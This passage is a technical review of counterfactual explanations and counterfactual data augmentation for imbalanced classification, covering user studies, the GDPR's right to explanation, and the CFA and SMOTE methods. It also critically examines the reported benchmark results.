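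The researchers gave the same images to four counterfactual methods. Three of them, including the search of Wachter and colleagues, made much smaller changes than the students did. When told to change as little as possible, the students made smaller edits, but these were still larger than the machines'. The students' digits were also more typical of the correct class, and the network classified them with higher confidence. In a pilot with five participants and drawings of objects, the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the methods that returned an answer made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

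The experiment by Delaney and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical members of the other class. The students made explanations rather than choosing between ones they were given. The tool, as described, showed them the network's original label but not whether their edits changed it, so they couldn't tell when they had edited just enough to change the label. The researchers also averaged all the students' versions of each digit before comparing them with the mach-generated ones. Averaging can't exaggerate the size of the typical edit, but it smooths out individual quirks and may make the result look more typical than any one student's drawing.

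Kuhl and colleagues found that counterfactuals with the smallest change had an advantage in a game about feeding aliens. Players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and their pack of aliens grew or shrank depending on the mixture. The hidden rule was that the second plant made the pack grow, but only alongside certain amounts of the fourth or fifth. After every two of the 12 rounds, players saw which choices would have given better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only counterfactuals from the model's training data, much like a nearest unlike neighbour. The researchers had expected the training examples to help more because these would show players what the data were like.

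After quality checks removed 26 of the 100 participants, the group given the closest counterfactuals did better, with a significant lead in the last two rounds. Players in the other group had to compare their choice with an example that differed from it more, which may have made it harder to tell which plants mattered. But the group with the closest counterfactuals was no better at naming the relevant plants afterwards, and both groups gave similar ratings for how useful and understandable the explanations were.

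The two experiments are compatible. The students already knew what a 5 looks like, but the players didn't know what aliens eat, so they couldn't judge whether a diet was realistic. A small change is probably more useful to someone trying to find out which feature matters, while a typical example is probably more useful to someone who needs to recognise the other class. A refused borrower may want a change that is small but still typical of approved applicants, since an income that only just crosses the boundary leaves no margin for error.

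The numerically smallest change may not be the easiest for the person to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compared the usual metrics with the preferences of 20 online workers, then gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days. It argues that measures of difficulty should depend on the individual, because a model's designer and the person who has to change may disagree about how hard a change is.

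### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but mentions the right to an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself. Wachter and colleagues argued that organisations should give counterfactuals anyway. Keane and colleagues point out that the legal case assumes that people can understand counterfactuals.

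The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the binding text more broadly in February 2025. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision was reached and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

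The judgment then comes close to describing a counterfactual. According to the judgment, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" used would have led to a different result. This allows such an explanation but doesn't require it. The judgment doesn't use the term "counterfactual explanation" or specify how many variations a company must describe.

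One sparse counterfactual might not meet the court's further requirement that people be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. An applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been enough learns that income mattered, but not that the model also used age or postcode. A bank would be safer if it also listed the data used.

A company can't refuse every explanation by claiming trade secrets. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The same rule could apply to a bank that explains a refusal by showing the applicant a real customer's record.

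According to the court, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Warren, Kuhl, Tešić and Upadhyay and their colleagues tested prediction, learning and advice rather than contesting a decision. The closest evidence comes from a 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues, which compared four kinds of explanation for biased and unbiased classifiers. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, explanations of how a changed input would alter the outcome made people better at spotting unfairness in individual cases, though Delaney and colleagues caution that the study used few test materials.

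## Making training data from counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual built for a refused applicant is a full row of feature values with a class attached, so a program can also add it to a training set. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding artificial instances to training data to improve the model. An artificial row only has to help the next model predict better, even if nobody understands the row or acts on it. Temraz, Kenny and colleagues tried this on records of grass growth in *Handling Climate Change Using Counterfactuals* (2021). Temraz and Keane then developed it into a general method for tables in which one outcome is rare, which they named Counterfactual Augmentation (CFA), in *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* (2021).

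### Why a rare outcome is hard to learn

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers who repaid and 50 who defaulted. Repayment is the majority class, default is the minority class, and the imbalance ratio is 1,000/50, or 20. (*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) instead uses the term for the minority's share of all instances, here about 0.05.) A model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time but never identifies a defaulter. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) gives a medical example. Its mammography data contain 10,923 normal samples and 260 calcifications, so a program that labels every sample normal would be 97.68% accurate. The paper also reports that ratios of about 100 to 1 are common in fraud detection.

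Models tend to give this useless answer because most learning algorithms count every error equally. In a group of similar applicants where ten repaid and three defaulted, the default rate is 23%, almost five times the bank's overall rate. But predicting default for the whole group causes ten errors and predicting repayment causes only three, so the model predicts repayment. The bank also has little evidence about where the decision boundary should be, since it has seen only 50 defaulters and they may differ from one another in many ways.

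The bank can respond without inventing any data. It can count each missed defaulter as 20 errors, or lower the score at which it predicts default. It can also balance the classes by deleting repaid loans at random, but that would discard 950 real records. Copying each defaulter's record 19 times keeps all the data but adds no information. Chawla and colleagues explain that a decision tree trained on copies draws small regions around the copied points, so it recognises those defaulters and few others.

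Making new minority instances is therefore one of many remedies. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, sort the remedies into those that change the data, change the learning procedure, or combine several models. No remedy was best throughout their benchmark. A practical advantage of changing the data is that almost any classifier can use the result. But if the data is balanced so that half the borrowers default, a model trained on it will predict too high a chance of default unless someone corrects its scores.

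### SMOTE and Borderline-SMOTE

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, makes new minority instances by interpolating between existing ones. It takes a minority instance p, finds its nearest neighbours within the minority class (five by default), picks one of them, m, at random, and computes

p_new = p + (m − p)δ,

where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new instance is a point on the straight line from p to m, and it gets the minority label. The pseudo-code that Chawla and colleagues printed does something slightly different, because it draws a fresh random number for each feature. The new point can then fall anywhere in the box that has p and m at opposite corners. Their text describes the line.

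Suppose each borrower has four features: age, income, loan and missed payments, with income and loan in thousands of pounds. Two defaulters are (40, 35, 10, 3) and (60, 20, 5, 2). At δ = 0.5, SMOTE produces the point halfway between them, (50, 27.5, 7.5, 2.5), even though the number of missed payments must be whole. This happens because SMOTE was designed for continuous features, as *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* notes. For tables that also contain categories, Chawla and colleagues offer a variant that gives the new instance the most common category among the neighbours.

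The half payment would look absurd in an explanation, but it probably does little harm in training. A decision tree that splits borrowers at "more than two missed payments" treats 2.5 the same as 3. A bigger problem is that SMOTE ignores the majority class. Suppose most defaulters are either very young or retired. If the data contain few of them, one of the nearest neighbours of a 22-year-old defaulter may be 70. SMOTE could then create a 46-year-old halfway between them and label that person a defaulter, although people of that age rarely default. Chawla and colleagues suspected this kind of overlap when, on a set of census data, their method did no better than deleting majority instances.

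Han, Wang and Mao (2005), in *Borderline-SMOTE*, use the majority class to decide where to interpolate. For each minority instance, they look at its nearest neighbours in the whole training set and count how many belong to the majority class. With ten neighbours, the rule works like this:

| Majority instances among the ten | Treatment of the minority instance |
|---|---|
| 10 | Noise, so the method ignores it |
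| 5 to 9 | In "danger", so the method makes new instances from it |
| 0 to 4 | Safe, so the method makes nothing from it |

The program draws lines from each instance in danger to its nearest minority neighbours, as in ordinary SMOTE. Han and colleagues reason that a classifier is most likely to misclassify cases near the boundary, so extra examples help most there. Another version of their method also draws a line from each instance in danger to its nearest majority neighbour, but places the new point at most halfway along it to keep it closer to the minority side.

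The rule for noise is risky when the minority class is very rare. If a genuine defaulter has no other defaulters nearby, all their neighbours belong to the majority class, so the method ignores them, even though these are the cases the bank knows least about. In their tests, Han and colleagues chose the number of neighbours so that about half the minority instances counted as in danger.

### How CFA makes a new defaulter

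CFA starts from native counterfactual pairs, which differ in at most two features. Temraz and Keane list these steps:

1. Find the native pairs in the training data. Each joins a majority instance to a minority instance. A majority instance that belongs to no pair is "unpaired".
2. For each unpaired majority instance, find the most similar majority instance that does belong to a pair.
3. Build a new instance. Take the values of the pair's match-features from the unpaired instance and the values of its difference-features from the pair's minority member. Add the result to the minority class.

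In the example below, the two paired borrowers are the same except that one missed three payments and defaulted. The unpaired borrower differs from the defaulter in all four features, so those two don't form a pair.

| | Age | Income (£000) | Loan (£000) | Missed payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, majority member | 40 | 35 | 10 | 0 | Repaid |
| Pair, minority member | 40 | 35 | 10 | 3 | Defaulted |
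| Unpaired borrower | 42 | 36 | 12 | 0 | Repaid |
| New instance | 42 | 36 | 12 | 3 | Default, by assumption |

Age, income and loan are match-features, so their values in the new instance (42, 36 and 12) come from the unpaired borrower. Missed payments is the only difference-feature, so its value, 3, comes from the defaulter. Every value occurs in a real record, which Temraz and Keane present as an advantage over interpolation.

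Keane and Smyth devised the copying step to explain a model's classification of a new applicant. CFA instead applies it to borrowers already in the training data, whose outcomes the bank knows, and always uses a majority-class case to create a minority-class one.

An illustration by Temraz and colleagues happens to show a case where the copying adds nothing new. A bank refused one customer a $5,000 loan but granted a $4,000 loan to another, who was otherwise the same except that she had been in her job six months longer. A third customer has the same features as the first, so applying the template to her produces an exact copy of the second. The new row contains something new only if the starting case differs from the refused case in the pair.

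CFA and SMOTE also put their new instances in different places. SMOTE puts them between existing defaulters, so if no real defaulter earned more than £60,000, no artificial one will either. CFA can put a defaulter beside any unpaired borrower who repaid, including in parts of the data where the bank has never seen a default. CFA's labels have the least support there.

The new instances can easily outnumber the real ones. If 50 of the 1,000 borrowers who repaid belong to pairs, the other 950 each produce an artificial defaulter. Added to the 50 real defaulters, they make up 95% of the defaulters in the enlarged table. The classes are equal here only because the number of paired borrowers happens to match the number of real defaulters. Temraz and Keane write that they ran every unpaired instance through CFA and balanced the classes exactly, but they don't explain how they added or removed instances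 to make the classes equal.

Adding this many altered copies should change what the model learns. In the bank's real data, defaulters may earn less than people who repaid, but most of the artificial defaulters will have the incomes of people who repaid, unless income is often a difference-feature. A model trained on the enlarged table will tend to rely more on missed payments and less on income. This helps if income was only a rough stand-in for payment habits, but hurts if low income itself makes default more likely.

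### The label problem

An unpaired borrower with an income of £200,000 might be (42, 200, 12, 0). If the data contain no pairs among high earners, the nearest paired borrower may still be the one on £35,000. The straight-line distance between them is about 165, compared with 3 in the earlier example, but CFA sets no limit on distance. So it produces (42, 200, 12, 3) and labels it a default, perhaps wrongly. The loan is 6% of a year's income, whereas the defaulter in the pair had borrowed 29%. Someone this rich may have missed three payments through carelessness and still repaid the loan.

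The explanation method guards against such cases by checking each new instance with the model. Temraz and Keane mention the same safeguard when they introduce CFA. In their example, they turn a healthy dairy cow into an ill one by giving it another cow's health history, and add that the new cow's class "needs to be verified by the underlying ML model". But neither the formal steps that follow nor the algorithm in Temraz and Keane (2025), *Augmenting The Weather*, which extends CFA, includes this check, though their programs may have. A reader who follows the printed steps will add every new instance to the minority class, whatever a model would predict for it.

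The omission could affect many rows. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, copying without revision changed the model's prediction for only about 40% of queries. If CFA's copies behaved similarly, a classifier trained on the original data would disagree with more than half of the new labels. This estimate is rough because the datasets and matching tolerances differ. Temraz and Keane expected CFA to work partly because evaluations in explainable AI had found such counterfactuals to be generally valid. That reason is weaker because the counterfactuals in those evaluations had passed the model check.

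Putting the check back would be easy, but it wouldn't show whether the labels are right. An explanation describes the model, so the model's output is the correct label. But training data should record what happens to borrowers, and the model can be wrong about that. The bank would also be running the check with the model it wants to improve. That model was trained on 20 repaid loans for every default, so it is biased towards predicting repayment and will reject some artificial defaulters whose labels are correct.

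### Where new information could come from

Suppose the bank uses its current model for the check and keeps only the new instances that the model classifies as defaults. The model already gets all of these right, so retraining has no mistakes to correct on them. Retraining could still move the boundary a little, because the extra rows give defaults more weight, but the bank could have done that by counting each missed defaulter several times. According to Temraz and Keane, a student project by Hasan had only modest success adding counterfactuals from DiCE, which takes its labels from the model. This result fits the argument, though one small project is weak evidence. Labels from one model may be more useful for training a different model, which can learn from them where the first model's boundary runs.

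A template works differently because its labels don't come from a model. In the example, two real people had the same age, income and loan, but one had missed three payments and defaulted. CFA makes a new row by applying this difference to a borrower on £36,000. It computes the row entirely from data the bank already had, so it adds no new observation. It does add an assumption, that a difference which went with default for one borrower would go with default for a similar one. SMOTE assumes that any point between two defaulters is also a defaulter. Either method can help a classifier that would not have generalised in that way by itself, provided the assumption is roughly true of the data.

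One pair is weak evidence for such an assumption. The defaulter may have lost a job, which the table doesn't record, and that may have caused both the missed payments and the default. Another borrower with three missed payments may have repaid. Many pairs with the same difference and the same change of outcome would be stronger evidence, but CFA uses only one pair for each new instance.

*Close to Reality* (2026) criticises counterfactual augmentation in general for being tied to individual instances, sensitive to the boundary a model has learned, and not designed for large-scale rebalancing. The second criticism applies to methods that take their labels from a model, but not to CFA's printed steps, which form pairs from recorded outcomes. The other two do apply to CFA. If 50 paired borrowers supply the templates for 950 new instances, each is used 19 times on average, and any chance feature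 of a pair is repeated in all of its copies.

A person can supply information that isn't in any row of the table. A loan officer who looks at (42, 200, 12, 3) might correct its label because, in the officer's experience, this borrower would probably repay. People can do this better in some fields than in others. Nobody can tell from four numbers whether a borrower will default, but someone who rewrites a film review to make it negative can read it and tell whether the edit worked, so researchers who augment text often pay people to edit it. For loans, the surest way to get new information is to lend to more people and record who repays, which is slow and expensive.

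### Counterfactuals as local adaptation rules

Temraz and Keane explain CFA's success by comparing it to the rules that case-based reasoning uses to adapt old solutions. Suppose a program has to price a flat with three bedrooms and four bathrooms, and the closest flat on record has three bedrooms and two bathrooms. If the program has a rule that each extra bathroom adds $5,000, it can raise the old price by $10,000. People used to write such rules by hand, but programs can also learn them by comparing records that differ in only a few features.

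On this account, a native counterfactual pair is a special adaptation rule for a change of class. In the loan example, the rule is that a borrower like this one who misses three payments will default. Temraz and Keane grant that this rule is less general than one learned from many pairs. They suggest it may work anyway because it is so constrained: the two borrowers are nearly identical, and CFA applies the rule only in their neighbourhood.

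The account is plausible, but the wealthy borrower shows that CFA isn't always as local as intended, because the nearest pair can be far from the unpaired instance. If the account is right, the new labels should be more reliable when the two are close, and limiting the distance should improve the method. The 2021 paper doesn't test this. It measures how well the finished classifiers perform, and those results don't separate the effect of good templates from other effects of adding hundreds of rows.

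The later paper also shows that a pair can easily suggest the wrong rule. Temraz and Keane describe a farm where grass grew well in a warm, wet July in 2016 and badly in a dry July in 2018. They draw the rule that low rainfall reduces growth, other things being equal, and transfer the lack of rain to another farm. But they also say that the two records differ in temperature and year, so other things were not equal. The rule about rain is surely sound, and farmers already knew it, but the pair alone doesn't establish it.

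### Settings to choose

The user of CFA has to choose a matching tolerance. Temraz and Keane put native pairs at under 1% of instances without a tolerance and about 5% with one. Their rule is ambiguously worded, but it seems to mean that two values match if they differ by no more than a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of £15,000, then £35,000 and £36,000 match. Temraz and Keane used the same rule for every dataset, but they say Keane and Smyth tuned the tolerance to each dataset so that treating close values as equal did not change the classification of any original instance.

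A looser tolerance gives more pairs but less reliable templates, as it does for explanations. When explanations are generated, the model check catches the failures. CFA's steps, as published, don't include this check, so they would add the failures to the training data.

Temraz and Keane keep the limit of two difference-features because it makes new instances more likely to be realistic. When a pair agrees on nearly everything, the new values are more likely to make sense alongside the old ones. The psychological reasons for the limit don't apply to training data. In pilot runs on the grass data, Temraz and colleagues tried pairs with three, four and five differences and saw no significant benefit. The best limit for other data is unknown, and a fixed limit is stricter for tables with more features. The datasets in the 2021 paper have between six and 19 features, so two differences can be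 a third of a row or about a tenth of it.

Temraz and Keane also suggest that at least 5% of the majority class should belong to native pairs, to provide templates for the other 95%, though they say they have not tested this figure systematically. It may be hard to reach when the minority class is tiny. One of their datasets has 2,050 majority instances and 25 minority ones. Five per cent of the majority is about 103 instances, so each minority instance would have to belong to about four pairs on average, and a single mislabelled one could corrupt several templates. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many real minority cases the new data is based on, so it is worth counting those too.

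The choice of distance matters here, as it does for explanations. The printed formula is unscaled Euclidean distance, so unless the user rescales the features first, the "nearest" pair will be the one with the closest incomes.

### The second stage of CFA-SMOTE

*Augmenting The Weather* adds SMOTE to CFA and calls the hybrid CFA-SMOTE. The first stage makes artificial minority instances from native pairs, as before. In the second, SMOTE interpolates between these artificial instances only. For each one, p′, the program finds its nearest neighbours among the others, picks one of them, m′, at random, and computes

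p′_new = p′ + (m′ − p′)δ.

Suppose the first stage produced (42, 36, 12, 3) and (46, 40, 14, 3) from the same pair. At δ = 0.5, the second stage adds (44, 38, 13, 3). Real minority instances affect the result only through the values the first stage copied from them.

Temraz and Keane give two reasons for combining CFA with SMOTE. SMOTE alone may create instances far from the decision boundary, where they contribute little. CFA's instances should lie close to the boundary, so interpolating between them fills in the border region. Temraz and Keane also expect the hybrid to produce fewer noisy instances than SMOTE alone.

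The border argument holds only if the first stage put its instances on the right side of the border. If it also produced the doubtful instance (42, 200, 12, 3), SMOTE may join that to (42, 36, 12, 3) and add a borrower on £118,000 who supposedly defaults, so one wrong label can lead to several. The hybrid also loses the benefit of copying real values. If two artificial defaulters from different pairs have two and three missed payments, the point halfway between them again has 2.5.

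The printed algorithm omits the limit on difference-features and pairs each instance with its nearest neighbour of the other class. As written, it would give every majority instance a partner and leave none for the first stage to work on, so anyone who reimplements the method has to add the limit. It is also unclear how many instances to keep from each stage. When there are few pairs, the first stage alone makes almost as many artificial instances as there are majority ones, so the second stage isn't needed to balance the classes, and its value must come from where it puts the extra points.

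## Tests on imbalanced tables

The main evidence for CFA is an experiment in the paper that introduced it. Temraz and Keane compared it with six SMOTE-type methods on 25 datasets and reported far larger gains for CFA than for any of the others.

They made the datasets from about ten public ones, mostly by treating one or two classes as the minority and some or all of the rest as the majority. The imbalance ratios range from 1.86 to 82, and the minority classes have between 17 and 1,586 instances. The 25 results are not fully independent, because seven of the datasets are versions of Abalone, which records the measurements and ages of shellfish, and another five come from one dataset about proteins in yeast cells.

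Temraz and Keane compared the counterfactual method with SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE and four other variants. ADASYN makes more artificial instances around minority cases that have many majority neighbours, and SVM-SMOTE makes them near an estimate of the decision boundary. Safe-Level-SMOTE avoids areas where the majority dominates, and SMOTE-RSB discards artificial instances that look like noise. Temraz and Keane used each method to make the classes equal in size, then trained four kinds of classifier and tuned their settings. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

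The table shows the number of datasets on which CFA had the highest AUC and the average of the reported AUCs over all 25 datasets. AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random minority instance above a random majority one.

| Classifier | Datasets where CFA was best | Average, no augmentation | Average, SMOTE | Average, CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
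| k-nearest neighbours | 19 | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.940 |
| Neural network | 16 | 0.873 | 0.892 | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.870 |

CFA also had the highest precision, the share of predicted minority instances that really are minority instances, in 70 of the 100 combinations of dataset and classifier. It had the highest recall, the share of minority instances that the model finds, in 61. It had the best F1, which combines precision and recall, on 23 datasets with random forests and on 22 with logistic regression.

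Logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, benefited least. On nine datasets, its AUC was lower with CFA than without augmentation. Temraz and Keane expect CFA to do worse where the decision boundary is noisy or unclear.

### The largest gains

Some of the improvements are hard to believe. In the Abalone-13-vs-R dataset, the model has to pick out 203 shellfish of age class 13 from 3,974 of all other ages. This is difficult because the others include classes 12 and 14, which are nearly the same size as class 13. The random forest's AUC rose from 0.750 without augmentation to 0.980 with CFA, while the best competing method reached 0.763. In another dataset, the model only has to separate class 13 from class 9. The AUC there was higher than on Abalone-13-vs-R without augmentation (0.812 against 0.750) but lower with CFA (0.912 against 0.980).

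CFA scored even higher on a wine dataset. The model uses chemical measurements to separate 25 white wines with a quality score of 3 or 9 from 1,457 with a score of 5, so the minority class combines some of the worst wines with some of the best. The random forest's AUC was 0.806 without augmentation, 0.839 with the best competing method and 0.999 with CFA. Across the 25 datasets, the random forest's AUC exceeded 0.97 on 21 with CFA and on four without augmentation.

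### What was in the test folds?

Temraz and Keane say they split the data before applying SMOTE and its variants, then tested each classifier on the remaining fold. For CFA, they say they found the native pairs in the training data and ran the unpaired instances through the method, and that "this augmented dataset was then used for testing". They may mean only that they used the augmented data in the experiment, but read literally, the quotation means that the test folds contained artificial instances.

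That would inflate the AUC. Take the bank from the previous section, with 1,000 borrowers who repaid, 50 who defaulted and 950 artificial defaulters. If all of them went into the five folds, each test fold would have 200 borrowers who repaid, 10 real defaulters and 190 artificial ones. Suppose the model ranks a real defaulter above a borrower who repaid 75% of the time, and an artificial defaulter 99% of the time. The AUC for the whole fold is the average over all 200 defaulters:

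(10 × 0.75 + 190 × 0.99) / 200 = 0.978.

The score looks excellent, but the bank's real defaulters are as hard to spot as before. The Abalone result could have arisen the same way. If CFA balanced the classes, about 95% of the minority instances were artificial. The forest would then reach the reported AUC of 0.980 if it scored about 0.99 on the artificial instances and 0.750 on the real ones, exactly its score without augmentation.

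Artificial defaulters are probably easy to recognise. CFA reuses each pair many times, so artificial defaulters in the test fold would share copied values with others in the training folds. A random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier can detect a particular value that recurs. Logistic regression can't do this as easily, because it has only one weight for each feature. This would explain why it gained least from CFA, although Temraz and Keane's point about noisy boundaries might explain it too.

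The precision and F1 scores also fit this reading. Suppose a model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of the people who repaid. With 10 defaulters and 200 people who repaid, it flags 28 people, 8 of them defaulters, so its precision is 29%. With 200 of each, it flags 180 people, 160 of them defaulters, so its precision rises to 89%, but its AUC need not change. With logistic regression, CFA had the best AUC on only ten datasets but the best F1 on 22. Extra minority instances in CFA's test folds would produce such a gap, though a more favourable threshold could explain part of it.

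The printed formula for AUC, (TP + TN)/2, also has a problem. If TP and TN are the shares of each class that the model classifies correctly, the formula gives the average accuracy across the two classes at one threshold, not the area under the ROC curve. The reported scores, however, look like areas. A forest trained without augmentation on about 20 unusual wines and more than a thousand ordinary ones would rarely predict the minority class, so its average accuracy would be close to 0.5, but the paper gives 0.806.

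The text doesn't settle whether the test folds were clean, and it has no link to code that would.

### Two datasets of poker hands

Two of the 25 datasets contain poker hands, so anyone who knows the rules of poker can check the labels. Each row is a hand, with ten features for the suits and ranks of its five cards. In the first dataset, the minority class contains 25 straight flushes (five consecutive cards of one suit), and the majority class contains 2,050 ordinary flushes (any other five cards of one suit).

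Suppose a native pair consists of the flush 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and the straight flush 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, both in hearts, which differ only in the last card. CFA then replaces the jack in the unpaired flush 3, 5, 6, 9, J with an 8 and labels the result a straight flush, but 3, 5, 6, 9, 8 is still an ordinary flush. Most of CFA's artificial hands would be wrong in this way, because changing one or two cards in a flush rarely produces five in a row.

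Even so, the random forest's AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.989, while the best SMOTE variant reached 0.829. A forest seems unlikely to learn to recognise real straight flushes from some two thousand ordinary hands mislabelled as straight flushes. It could easily learn to recognise the mislabelled hands themselves, but that would raise its AUC only if the test folds also contained such hands.

The second dataset has the same 25 straight flushes, but the majority consists of 1,460 full houses, hands with three cards of one rank and two of another. A full house contains only two ranks and at most two cards of any suit. It therefore differs from a straight flush, card by card, in at least three ranks and three suits. That is at least six of the ten features, and CFA allows only two to differ. The matching tolerance doesn't reduce the number of differences, because a tenth of a standard deviation is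 less than one step in rank or suit.

No native pair can exist in this dataset, so CFA should have added nothing and left the scores unchanged, but they changed for all four classifiers. The neural network's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.922 and that of k-nearest neighbours from 0.989 to 0.911, while the random forest's rose from 0.959 to 0.980. The program that produced these scores can't have followed the printed two-feature rule here. It may have used a looser rule on other datasets as well, in which case the experiment tested a different method from the one in the paper.

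On two of the Abalone datasets, CFA's AUC equals that of the unaugmented model to four decimal places for all four classifiers, presumably because the program found no usable pairs to serve as templates. The table above counts these ties as losses for CFA. On one of the two datasets, ADASYN improved the AUC of k-nearest neighbours from 0.841 to 0.899, while CFA left it unchanged. Safe-Level-SMOTE matches the unaugmented scores in the same way on three datasets.

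### Counterfactuals found by search

Counterfactuals can also come from a search instead of native pairs, but the reported gains are then much smaller. Luo and Liu (2020), in *Counterfactual-based minority oversampling for imbalanced classification*, start from a majority instance and try random changes, beginning with the most important feature. They keep the nearest result that a classifier assigns to the minority class. Temraz and Keane point out that this applies the approach of Wachter and colleagues to a new purpose.

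Luo and Liu tested the method on four real datasets with six classifiers, against two SMOTE variants and a method that deletes majority instances. They measured the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of the model's accuracy on minority instances and its accuracy on majority instances. Their method had the highest G-mean in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset and classifier, but in 14 of those it led the best rival by less than 0.01, and its largest lead was 0.031. They describe the improvement as about 5–15%, which is more than any of the method's leads over the best rival.

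Only one of their tables includes a model trained without resampling. It covers boosted decision trees on a dataset about the layout of printed pages, with results averaged over ten runs. Of 1,998 test cases, the model without resampling classified 1,941 correctly and the counterfactual method 1,944. The counterfactual method got five more minority cases right and two more majority cases wrong. The two SMOTE variants did slightly worse than the model without resampling.

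Hasan and Talbert (2021), in *Counterfactual Examples for Data Augmentation*, looked at small datasets, not imbalanced ones. They trained a neural network on the Adult income data, then used DiCE to make 1,000 counterfactuals from the records of 400 people. The table gives the accuracy of three other models in their six experiments. "Full" counterfactuals come from a network trained on the whole dataset, and "small" ones come from a network trained on a tenth of it.

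| Training data | Test data | Decision tree | Random forest | Bagged trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Adult | Real rows | 78.1% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| A fifth of Adult | Real rows | 72.8% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| A fifth of Adult plus full counterfactuals | Mixture | 77.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Full counterfactuals only | Real rows | 77.9% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| A fifth of Adult plus small counterfactuals | Mixture | 76.8% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
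| Small counterfactuals only | Real rows | 76.1% | 78.2% | 79.9% |

About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted the lower income would be more accurate than all three models trained on a fifth of the data. The counterfactuals raised accuracy by about three to five points, from slightly below that of this constant guess to slightly above it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models became better at finding high earners.

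In the two "mixture" experiments, Hasan and Talbert added the counterfactuals before splitting the data, so the test set contained some of them. Roughly a tenth of the test rows would have been counterfactuals. If the models classified nearly all of them correctly, these rows would account for about half the gain or more.

The experiments that trained on counterfactuals alone avoid this problem because they used real rows for testing. But the full counterfactuals got their labels from a network trained on the whole dataset, and someone with little data wouldn't have such a network. The last row of the table is closer to that person's situation. Its test set may have been small, since the paper describes it both as a fifth of the original data and as equal in size to a fifth of the counterfactuals. If the second description is right, the test set had about 200 people and the accuracy has a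 standard error of almost three percentage points.

Hasan and Talbert also replaced the counterfactuals with rows from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn to imitate real data. Accuracy then fell to between 58% and 73%. This was worse than with no augmentation at all, so the counterfactuals' better result in this comparison is only weak evidence for them. A follow-up, *Data Augmentation using Counterfactuals* (Mehedi Hasan and Talbert, 2022), used the same Adult data to compare close counterfactuals with diverse ones.

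### Newer oversampling methods

The best evidence for templates outside the original group comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Resolving Multi-Class Imbalance using Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. They extended CFA to problems with more than two classes and called the result CFA-MC. They held back 20% of each dataset and say that they tested on the original rows. Their measure is macro F1, which calculates F1 for each class separately and takes the average. These are their results for random forests:

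| Dataset | No augmentation | SMOTE | ADASYN | CFA-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Abalone | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| White wine | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

CFA-MC also did best with k-nearest neighbours and a neural network on all three datasets. If the test rows were all real, these gains can't come from testing on artificial rows.

Other details weaken the result. CFA-MC restores the model check that CFA's printed steps leave out, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say which rows they used to train the model. If those rows included test rows, information about the test set could have leaked through the instances the model accepted. Macro F1 gives a class with five members as much weight as one with hundreds. The smaller class would have only about one member in the test set, so a single split can produce large differences by luck.

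The description of the method is inconsistent too. In the figure, the new values come from a minority instance, as in CFA, but in the written steps the program starts from a minority instance and copies values from an instance of another class, which makes the new minority instance look less like its own class. The paper also gives the range of imbalance ratios as 1.86 to 82, but those are the extremes of Temraz and Keane's 25 datasets, and they come from a diabetes dataset and a poker dataset that Nguyen and colleagues didn't use. Nguyen and colleagues have put their experimental results online, so other researchers could look into these points.

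In *BCONDS*, Qureshi, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) use a search like Luo and Liu's but restrict it to the border between the classes. They find minority instances with many majority neighbours, drop neighbours that look like noise, and make counterfactuals from the rest. They report that, on four medical datasets, the method's AUC was on average 9.6% higher than that of other oversampling methods, and its G-mean 5.9% higher.

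The comparison can't show that BCONDS caused the improvement. It doesn't include a model trained on the unaugmented data, and the competing methods' scores seem to come from other papers, which may have used different data splits. Qureshi and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for each dataset "to get the best results". They also checked new labels with a random forest trained on "the original dataset", which may have included the test rows.

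The noise filter doesn't seem to have removed difficult cases from the test sets, because the reported accuracies match whole numbers of correct predictions out of 231, 92, 171 and 59, which are 30% of each dataset. But the test sets are small, and in the smallest, one patient changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

The F1 scores in this study can also mislead. On the Haberman data, about survival after breast cancer surgery, the random forest had an F1 of 0.82. Together with the accuracy and the G-mean, this implies that it correctly classified 56 of the 66 patients who survived at least five years (the majority class), but only 12 of the 26 who died within five years. The F1 score therefore measures how well the model predicts the more common outcome.

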